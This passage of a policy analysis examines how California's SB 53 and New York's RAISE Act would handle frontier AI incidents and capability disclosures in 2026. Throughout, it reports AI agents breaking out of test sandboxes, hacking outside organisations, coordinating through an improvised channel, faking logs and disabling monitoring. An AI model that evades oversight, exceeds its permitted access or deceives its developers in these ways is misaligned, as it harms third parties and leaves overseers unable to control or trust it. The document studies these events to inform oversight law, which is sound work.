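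SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to its deception category, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that injured someone even if it happened during a test. Press reports have often overstated this exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

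OpenAI's test does not fit that description. Arnold and Llerena say it was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of offensive cyber skills, and that as far as they know, its designers did not contemplate an attack on a real company. The law covers the developer's own controls, and OpenAI invited the models to defeat only those of the practice targets. This undercuts what would be OpenAI's best reply, that by running a hacking test with the filters off, it invited the models to get past controls.

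An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model shows where the exclusion might apply. In April, KQED reports, a researcher challenged an early version of the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos then also built a route to the wider internet. If it had deceived its developer to break out, Anthropic could have argued that the test was designed to produce that behaviour. The exclusion might not cover deception used to build the internet route, because the researcher had not asked for one.

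The remaining condition is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet because the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. Many further steps would have to follow before an intrusion like this one led to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. Lindsay also testified that three unusual circumstances had combined: the agents' improvised communication channel, a highly persistent unreleased model, and tests with reduced safeguards. He said these did not represent normal deployment.

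On the other hand, the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Hundreds of them also cooperated, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Lau and colleagues note that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in its account, and Lindsay told the hearing that AI could now conduct cyberattacks autonomously from end to end. These statements make it harder for the company to argue that the breach revealed nothing new about the risk. The unusual circumstances help its case only somewhat, because developers routinely test capable models with reduced safeguards.

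Whether OpenAI had to report depends mostly on the risk condition. If, for illustration, a lawyer thinks this condition is 50 per cent likely to hold and each of the other three 90 per cent likely, all independently, the chance that all four hold is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36 per cent. The risk condition would have to be about 69 per cent likely before a report was more likely due than not. This is why even strong evidence of deception doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report.

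### When a report would have been due

If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident by 21 July, its 15 days to report it ended by 5 August, before the hearing. But if only the concealment made the incident reportable, the 15 days might have started when OpenAI learned of the faked logs. If that was as late as 26 August, it would have had until 10 September. So even if Snow was right on 10 August, his answer would not have covered what OpenAI learned afterwards.

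New York's law was not yet in effect. Under its 72-hour rule, a report would have been due on 29 August if OpenAI had learned the relevant facts on 26 August.

A mandatory report might have told officials very little beyond OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, which identified the models, the purpose of the test and the victim. A duty to report would matter more if the company preferred to stay silent and the victim did not notice the breach.

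### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the Assembly hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of a sandbox. They had been told they had no internet access, and the organisations' names were very similar to those of the fictional targets.

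Anthropic's breaches show a different gap in the law. Three organisations suffered intrusions, but SB 53 apparently did not require Anthropic to report them. According to Guru, the models did not deceive the company, so the deception category would not apply however dangerous their hacking skills were. She added that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty would not have covered it anyway.

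Several other incidents became known in 2026. The table draws on CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) as well as the sources above.

| Incident | How it came to light | Account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July | The victim disclosed the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later | Arnold and Llerena |
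| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic searched its logs and disclosed the breaches on 30 July | California State Assembly |
| A Meta system entered an outside organisation's systems | Meta disclosed it | Mission Local |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in early September | Mission Local |
| OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | OpenAI disclosed it in late September after a review | CBS News |
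| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to California | The attorney general described it in a lawsuit in November | IBTimes UK |

AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, a Swiss wire report, says Google's AI also entered other companies' systems during tests. No incident in the table is known to have reached the public or the government through a mandatory SB 53 report.

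A later discovery comes closer to the wording of the deception category than most of these. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Disabling a monitor plainly subverts monitoring, and the evaluation exclusion would not apply if this happened during ordinary internal work. It would still be debatable whether the agents used deception and whether the event demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

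The largest figure came from a law enforcement investigation. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI admitted to the state's lawyers that its agents had escaped its control during tests in more than 80 cases. OpenAI identified these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Still, it suggests that the incidents described individually are a small part of what OpenAI has seen. An official who knew only about the Hugging Face breach could easily have mistaken a recurring problem for an isolated event.

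### What federal officials were told

Federal officials could have read about the attack on 16 July and about OpenAI's role on 21 July. What they learned privately is harder to establish. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this statement which agencies OpenAI contacted, what it told them, and whether it did so before the public announcement.

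Lindsay testified at the August hearing that OpenAI had already begun sharing lessons about safe testing with "US Casey" (almost certainly a transcription error for CAISI) and its British counterpart. This is the clearest evidence of contact with a federal AI body, and it means CAISI had probably received something within 20 days of OpenAI's disclosure. But OpenAI chose what to share, and the lessons may not have included a full account of the attack. Snow also testified that California's cybersecurity centre was coordinating directly with CISA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, but he did not say what it had told them about this breach.

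Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. Lau and colleagues report that 20 House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the heads of the leading AI companies, and that more than 50 public interest organisations urged Congress to investigate the breach.

No federal agency with legal powers of investigation was publicly involved until the end of September, when the FTC's investigation came to light. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' activity on the two government websites the week before, so federal agencies were already known to be among those affected. The company said it had notified affected organisations. The federal government learned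 about these events, in some cases quickly, but it depended on victims, journalists and what the companies chose to tell it.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered the breach?

Senator Wiener says his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered the breach. He told Mission Local that the breach could have triggered the bill in several ways. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its official summary, in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, also describes a duty to report each AI safety incident affecting a covered model.

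He is probably right that the breach would have fitted the older bill more easily. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Nobody would have had to prove deception. But the bill required evidence of increased risk, so OpenAI could still have made its strongest argument against reporting under SB 53.

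Audits might have made a bigger difference than the reporting rule. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and only on agreed terms. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded an auditor's unredacted report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that such audits would have come with a duty to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Both claims are informed guesses, because the bill never took effect.

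Newsom's office replied that its critics were ignoring SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which its drafters had designed to be updated as threats changed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made a more substantial objection, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's breaches lend this some support, since one of the models involved was below the frontier. But the objection also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed, because it relies on a size threshold too. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

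### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI around the start of September. He said his office had been engaged with the incident from the beginning, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At the end of September, he served OpenAI a subpoena with further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company and its models.

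Other states had also begun to ask questions. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, with answers due on 14 September. Lau and colleagues report that he wanted records of the intrusion, the tests that preceded it, the company's safety measures, and any staff who had raised concerns. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to include little of this in an incident report.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, the Associated Press reports. Proof that they did so during the Hugging Face breach would strengthen the argument that OpenAI should have filed a report.

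According to IBTimes UK, the lawsuit's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, and endangered the public. Neither claim requires him to show that the breach was a critical safety incident.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order requiring it to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*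 (2026).

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on Bonta's allegations when he filed the case. He told the court that the full extent of OpenAI's violations was still unknown because of the company's misrepresentations and lack of transparency.

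## What do the regular filings reveal about new capabilities?

SB 53's regular filings can reveal a capability jump before release, but only if the developer has assessed the relevant risk and the next filing comes soon enough. California requires three of these filings. A large frontier developer explains in a frontier AI framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer describes a model it is releasing in a transparency report. A large frontier developer also sends Cal OES a confidential internal-use summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. Only the internal-use summary regularly covers models the public has not seen, so it is the closest to the quarterly reports that the federal government proposed in 2024.

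| | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Large frontier developers |
| When | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
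| Who receives it | The public | The public | Cal OES |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws | The same | No redaction rule, but the developer decides what to summarise |
| Would it show a jump before release? | No | Only if the developer publishes early | Possibly, if an assessment covered it |

A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

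### Frontier AI frameworks

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must then follow its framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that the act covers internal use because models can create risks even when only employees use them.

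A company's framework helps officials interpret its later announcements. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework divides cyber capability into three tiers. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. If OpenAI announces that a model has reached Tier 3, officials know roughly what it can do. But the framework doesn't reveal which tier an unreleased model has reached. OpenAI also applies the framework's process to internal models only "in some cases", to address the risk that they will circumvent oversight.

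California leaves such choices to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify," in which companies design their own risk practices because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, arguing on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, considers the compliance document much thinner because it defines risk tiers without binding the company to particular safeguards. Anthropic believes SB 53 prevents companies from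 quietly abandoning their transparency practices later. But the act can hold a developer to its safety commitments only if they appear in the compliance framework, since it doesn't oblige developers to follow voluntary policies. It does forbid developers from making materially misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk.

Requiring developers to comply with their frameworks is still an improvement on voluntary promises. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 per cent and argued that the threshold didn't apply to coding models. A large frontier developer that departed from its SB 53 framework in this way today could be breaking the law.

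### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model it deploys, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

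Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore let thousands of employees use a model for months, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing a transparency report.

The duty also applies to a substantially modified model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains its method in its framework. One Google update suggests how such decisions could delay a published assessment. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had carried out further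 safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If she is right, people used a much more capable model for seven days before Google published an assessment of it.

### Internal-use summaries

One sentence of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. Almost every phrase in that sentence leaves the developer some choice.

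"Any assessment" means that a developer can't leave out an assessment it has made, but the sentence doesn't require it to make one. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the framework, which must explain how the developer assesses risks from internal use and how it reviews assessments before using a model extensively. A developer that promises to assess every internal model each month must do so, but a promise to make assessments "where appropriate" commits it to very little.

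The act lists four items that an incident report must contain, but it doesn't list what a summary must contain. A developer could leave the model's name, its test scores and the safeguards around it out of a summary. The proposed federal rule would have covered red-team results.

The words "resulting from internal use" narrow the duty further. Developers often test a model's hacking skill to find out whether criminals could misuse it after release. That is an assessment of risk from deployment, so a developer could reasonably leave it out of the filing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the company's work on cyber risk had so far focused mainly on misuse. The act also doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether the term covers only employees' everyday work or also training and testing, such as the internal test that agents were taking when they attacked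 Hugging Face.

The developer whose half-trained model became much better at breaking into programs between March and May might have nothing to send Cal OES, because a test score is not in itself an assessment of catastrophic risk. But if the model already counted as a frontier model, and the developer's staff wrote an assessment of the risk that it would attack outside systems while employees used it, the developer would have to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment.

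Another weakness is that a summary can reach Cal OES months after a worrying assessment. Suppose a developer sends a summary on 31 March and completes such an assessment on 1 April. On a three-month schedule, Cal OES would hear about it on 30 June, 90 days later. On a six-month schedule, it would hear on 30 September, after 182 days. The schedule must be reasonable, but the developer sets it and needs only to inform Cal OES in writing.

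The act also refers to "written updates, as appropriate". This could mean updates to the schedule or to the summary. If it means the summary, a developer might have to tell Cal OES about a serious new finding before its next regular filing. Cal OES quotes the sentence on its portal page without explaining it.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Confidentiality can make a summary more useful, since a company can describe a dangerous ability without informing criminals. But outsiders can't tell whether a summary lacks detail or is missing, and even within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may read it.

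### The incentive to assess less

The duty covers only the assessments a developer has made, so a developer can report less by making fewer of them. If an assessment finds a serious risk, a state office will have a record of it, and the developer's own framework may require it to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer can avoid both consequences by not making the assessment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described a similar pressure. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy's old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky didn't believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but not that it has distorted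 an assessment.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Companies need to know what their models can do to sell them and protect their own systems. They must summarise their assessments at release, and an obvious gap would attract questions. Skipping an assessment they promised in their framework would break the law. These pressures are weakest when a model is unreleased and the framework doesn't mention its new ability.

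Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the duty to publish results covers the assessments developers conduct, and argues that transparency alone is insufficient. California could weaken developers' incentive to assess less by setting minimum standards for assessments, which the act lacks.

### When GPT-6 Astra's abilities became public

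GPT-6 Astra allows an unusually precise comparison because OpenAI disclosed when it reached its conclusion about the model. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. This is the highest level in the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its definition closely matches Tier 3 in the newer governance framework. OpenAI told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

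| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did SB 53 require a public document? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced this conclusion | No |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described some test results | No |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing Astra | Yes, a transparency report |

OpenAI could lawfully have waited 28 days, until the release, to publish anything about Astra's abilities, and longer if it had postponed the release. An internal-use summary might not have come sooner. If OpenAI sent its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the next one would have been due on 30 September, 55 days after the conclusion and almost four weeks after the release.

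The announcement of 7 August came quickly but contained no test scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave more detail on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. An official who relied on public documents would have waited 26 days for this evidence. CAISI may have known more, since OpenAI had said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test the model.

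This disclosure was also voluntary. About two weeks earlier, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had told Fortune (2026) that a different OpenAI model, deployed internally, appeared to meet the criteria for Critical already, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI later stated that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face breach and that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. While a model remains unreleased, SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the test results that could show whether it has reached Critical.

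### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public challenge over the duty to comply with a framework came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level.

The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. The group claimed that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

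OpenAI denied this, Fortune reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company had written in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

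The system card also contains evidence that supports the critics. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also said that its monitoring of internal use did not work in real time and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. CAISI, which tested the model before release, observed that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. CAISI experts took part in the testing, so this doesn't prove that the model could work that long alone, but it weakens OpenAI's conclusion. Calvin and two other commentators also rejected the claim that the framework was ambiguous.

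If a court agreed with the critics about the wording, good faith might not protect OpenAI. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with a framework. OpenAI's better defence would be that the text supports its reading. It might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was not its framework under SB 53. In May, almost four months after the release, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework for that role. Future disputes will probably be about that newer document, in which OpenAI undertakes to tailor its safeguards "as appropriate", a commitment that is harder to violate.

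The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No known public finding has settled the dispute, and both claims in Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI were brought under other laws.

The filing disclosed the High rating to the public on release day. Federal testers had already learned about the model's abilities through CAISI's voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, not through California's law.

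### New York's framework duties

From 1 January 2027, New York will also require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their capability thresholds. Gallagher criticizes lawmakers for giving the companies' voluntary frameworks legal force while leaving the companies to write them and check their own compliance. That criticism applies to both states. OpenAI already uses one framework for California and the European Union, so it may publish much the same text for New York.

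If New York's DFS office also receives internal-use summaries, those summaries will draw on the same companies' assessments. Sending them to a second office would add little early warning unless New York also required particular assessments or a shorter schedule.

### What independent audits would add

An outside auditor could reduce a developer's incentive to assess less by checking whether it did the assessments it promised and reported them accurately. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53*, their analysis of that version, that the requirement would begin only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers later dropped the audit requirement.

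On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing. SB 813 will establish a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Despite its headline, the CBS report doesn't mention any requirement that frontier developers commission an audit. The two laws may therefore do more at first to make credible audits available than to get developers to commission them.

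Illinois's SB 315 goes further and calls for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit would give poor early warning, because if an auditor finished in January and a model improved sharply in February, the next audit might be 11 months away. But an audit could make the companies' other filings more reliable, especially if the auditor could compare an internal-use summary with the full assessment it summarizes.

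Auditors also need something definite to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law relied on methods that did not yet exist. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to satisfy. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required before checking whether the company had done it. But an auditor with access to the internal test results could have examined OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which outside critics could not do.

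## Which state offices receive the reports, and what can they do?

California's incident reports go to an emergency agency, and New York's will go to a financial regulator. Neither office can fine a developer for failing to report an incident, because only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty. The main difference between the offices is that New York's can write rules requiring more information when reports lack detail, while California's can only request it. California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, but no count of the reports received is publicly known.

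| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Cal OES, through its cybersecurity centre | DFS office |
| Known budget for the law | No figure given at the August 2026 hearing | $10.4 million |
| Getting more information about an incident | By request | By request, or by regulation |
| Making rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules | Wider power, after public notice and comment |
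| Attorney general's penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Receiving office's own penalties | None | $1,000 a day for failing to register or pay fees |
| First annual report on incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares it with the California and New York laws but does not name the office that will receive reports under SB 315.

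### Cal OES

Developers submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries to Cal OES through an online portal that belongs to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center dates from 2018, and its main job is to protect the state's infrastructure, economy and computer networks from cyberattacks.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review each incident report from a developer but gives little guidance on what staff should do next. On 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the centre was still establishing standard operating procedures. According to the CalMatters transcript, these will set out how the state can respond and which agencies should take part. In November, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors still listed the triage of incident information (deciding what to deal with first) among California's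 early design choices.

Cal OES can ask a developer for more detail, and a company that wants good relations with the state will probably provide it. But SB 53 does not let the agency compel an answer, inspect the company's records or test the model. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required companies to answer follow-up questions. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI in September, but they are better suited to investigating suspected lawbreaking than to clarifying a sentence in a short report.

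Cal OES can't widen the reporting duty either. Under the act, it can make rules only to accept equivalent federal rules in place of the state's. The Department of Technology advises on which developers and models the law should cover, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this advice goes to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to act on it. Snow told the August hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed.

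He gave no figures for the staff or money behind the SB 53 work. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report at the University of Oxford, has since moved to Cal OES, a sign that the agency has hired from the AI policy field. But one hire doesn't show how many people there could assess a frontier model.

### The DFS office

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated sent the reports instead to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general kept the power to seek fines for reporting failures.

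The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026 it got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the Deputy Director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday). The announcement did not name a director for the whole office. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months, and that DFS employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law.

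The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. New York is putting slightly more into receiving and policing these filings than CAISI, the federal government's main AI testing body, has for all its work in a year. The sums pay for different things, though, because New York will spend part of its money on building systems, and CAISI's staff test models as well as reading about them.

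Registration opened in November 2026, as planned. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November that large frontier developers could register until 1 January 2027. DFS has also issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Neither outlet mentions a proposed regulation, so the office will probably start with only the statute and this guidance.

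California largely lets developers set their own reporting schedule. But in New York, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if DFS agrees, according to the law firm Davis Polk's reading of the act.

### What New York added to California's model

New York's final law follows California's closely, but it adds three things that concern the office itself.

The first addition is a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years or when its ownership changes. The statement lists the company's names, principal place of business and New York offices. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, at least 5 per cent of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DFS can require further information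 in the statement.

Although none of this describes a model's abilities, it gives New York a list of the companies that owe it quarterly summaries, so an official can notice when one fails to arrive. California has no such register, and an official there who hears nothing from a company may not know whether it has ignored the law, has made no assessments, or falls below the thresholds. The ownership details resemble one part of the revoked federal duty, under which companies had to report who owned and held a model's weights. They would show a foreign investor with a 5 per cent stake, but not who has access to the weights.

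Large developers must also fund the office, each paying a proportionate share of DFS's costs for administering the act. If those costs were $10.4 million a year and six companies split them equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. The real shares will differ, and the costs should fall once the computer systems are built. But a company could easily pay more in yearly fees than the maximum fine for a first violation. The fees should make the office's funding steadier than an ordinary budget would, since companies can't stop paying when they dislike its decisions.

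The last addition, rulemaking power, could do the most for federal visibility in the long run. The DFS office can adopt regulations to implement the law, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. It could ask for the model's name and the company's response in each incident report. The wording might also allow a rule requiring developers to report when a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer could object that a power to "consider" such requirements is weaker than a power to impose them, or that a threshold rule goes beyond what lawmakers intended.

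Either way, the office must publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, so the power can help improve next year's reports but is nearly useless for getting answers about an incident that has just happened.

### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer. Violations include failing to file a required document, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to MultiState.

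The smallest company that could face these fines has $500 million in yearly revenue. For that company, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue and $3 million is 0.6 per cent. The original fines would have been 2 and 6 per cent. Most frontier model developers above the revenue threshold will be well above it, so the fines will be a smaller share of their revenue.

A fine also deters only if someone is likely to find the violation. Suppose a developer decides that an awkward incident does not meet the legal definition, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the state will discover it and disagree. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for not reporting is at most $200,000. The developer also risks damage to its reputation and a lawsuit under other laws. Bonta's case against OpenAI, which seeks profits and a court order as well as penalties, is probably a stronger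 deterrent than anything in SB 53.

The DFS office's own penalties are smaller and cover only its administrative rules. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to keep an accurate disclosure statement on file or to pay the fees, and it can recover the unpaid fees and its costs. A company that refused to register for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. The attorney general could seek a larger fine for the same failure, because the disclosure statement is a required document. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

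New York's RAISE Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, but Davis Polk found that it provides no penalty for doing so. The act does penalize false statements about whether a large developer has followed its framework. A company that described a dangerous model as safe might therefore escape a RAISE Act fine if it had said nothing false about its framework, although the attorney general might still be able to use other laws.

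On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce New York's law, before the law's duties begin. The unit matters because the DFS employees who read the reports will not bring the cases. If they notice that a summary contradicts a company's published framework, the attorney general's staff will have to pursue it. California divides the work in the same way, with Cal OES reading the filings and the attorney general enforcing the law.

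That split may make a company more candid, especially about an incident it might not have to report, because the officials who receive the report cannot fine the company for what it says. But both states allow the receiving office to pass reports to the attorney general, so a careful lawyer will still write the report with a possible lawsuit in mind.

An official who reads an alarming report can currently warn others and ask questions, but neither receiving office can order a developer to stop training or using a dangerous model. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Governor Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. It also reports that recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would let the state order an emergency shutdown.

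### Emergency staff and bank regulators as readers

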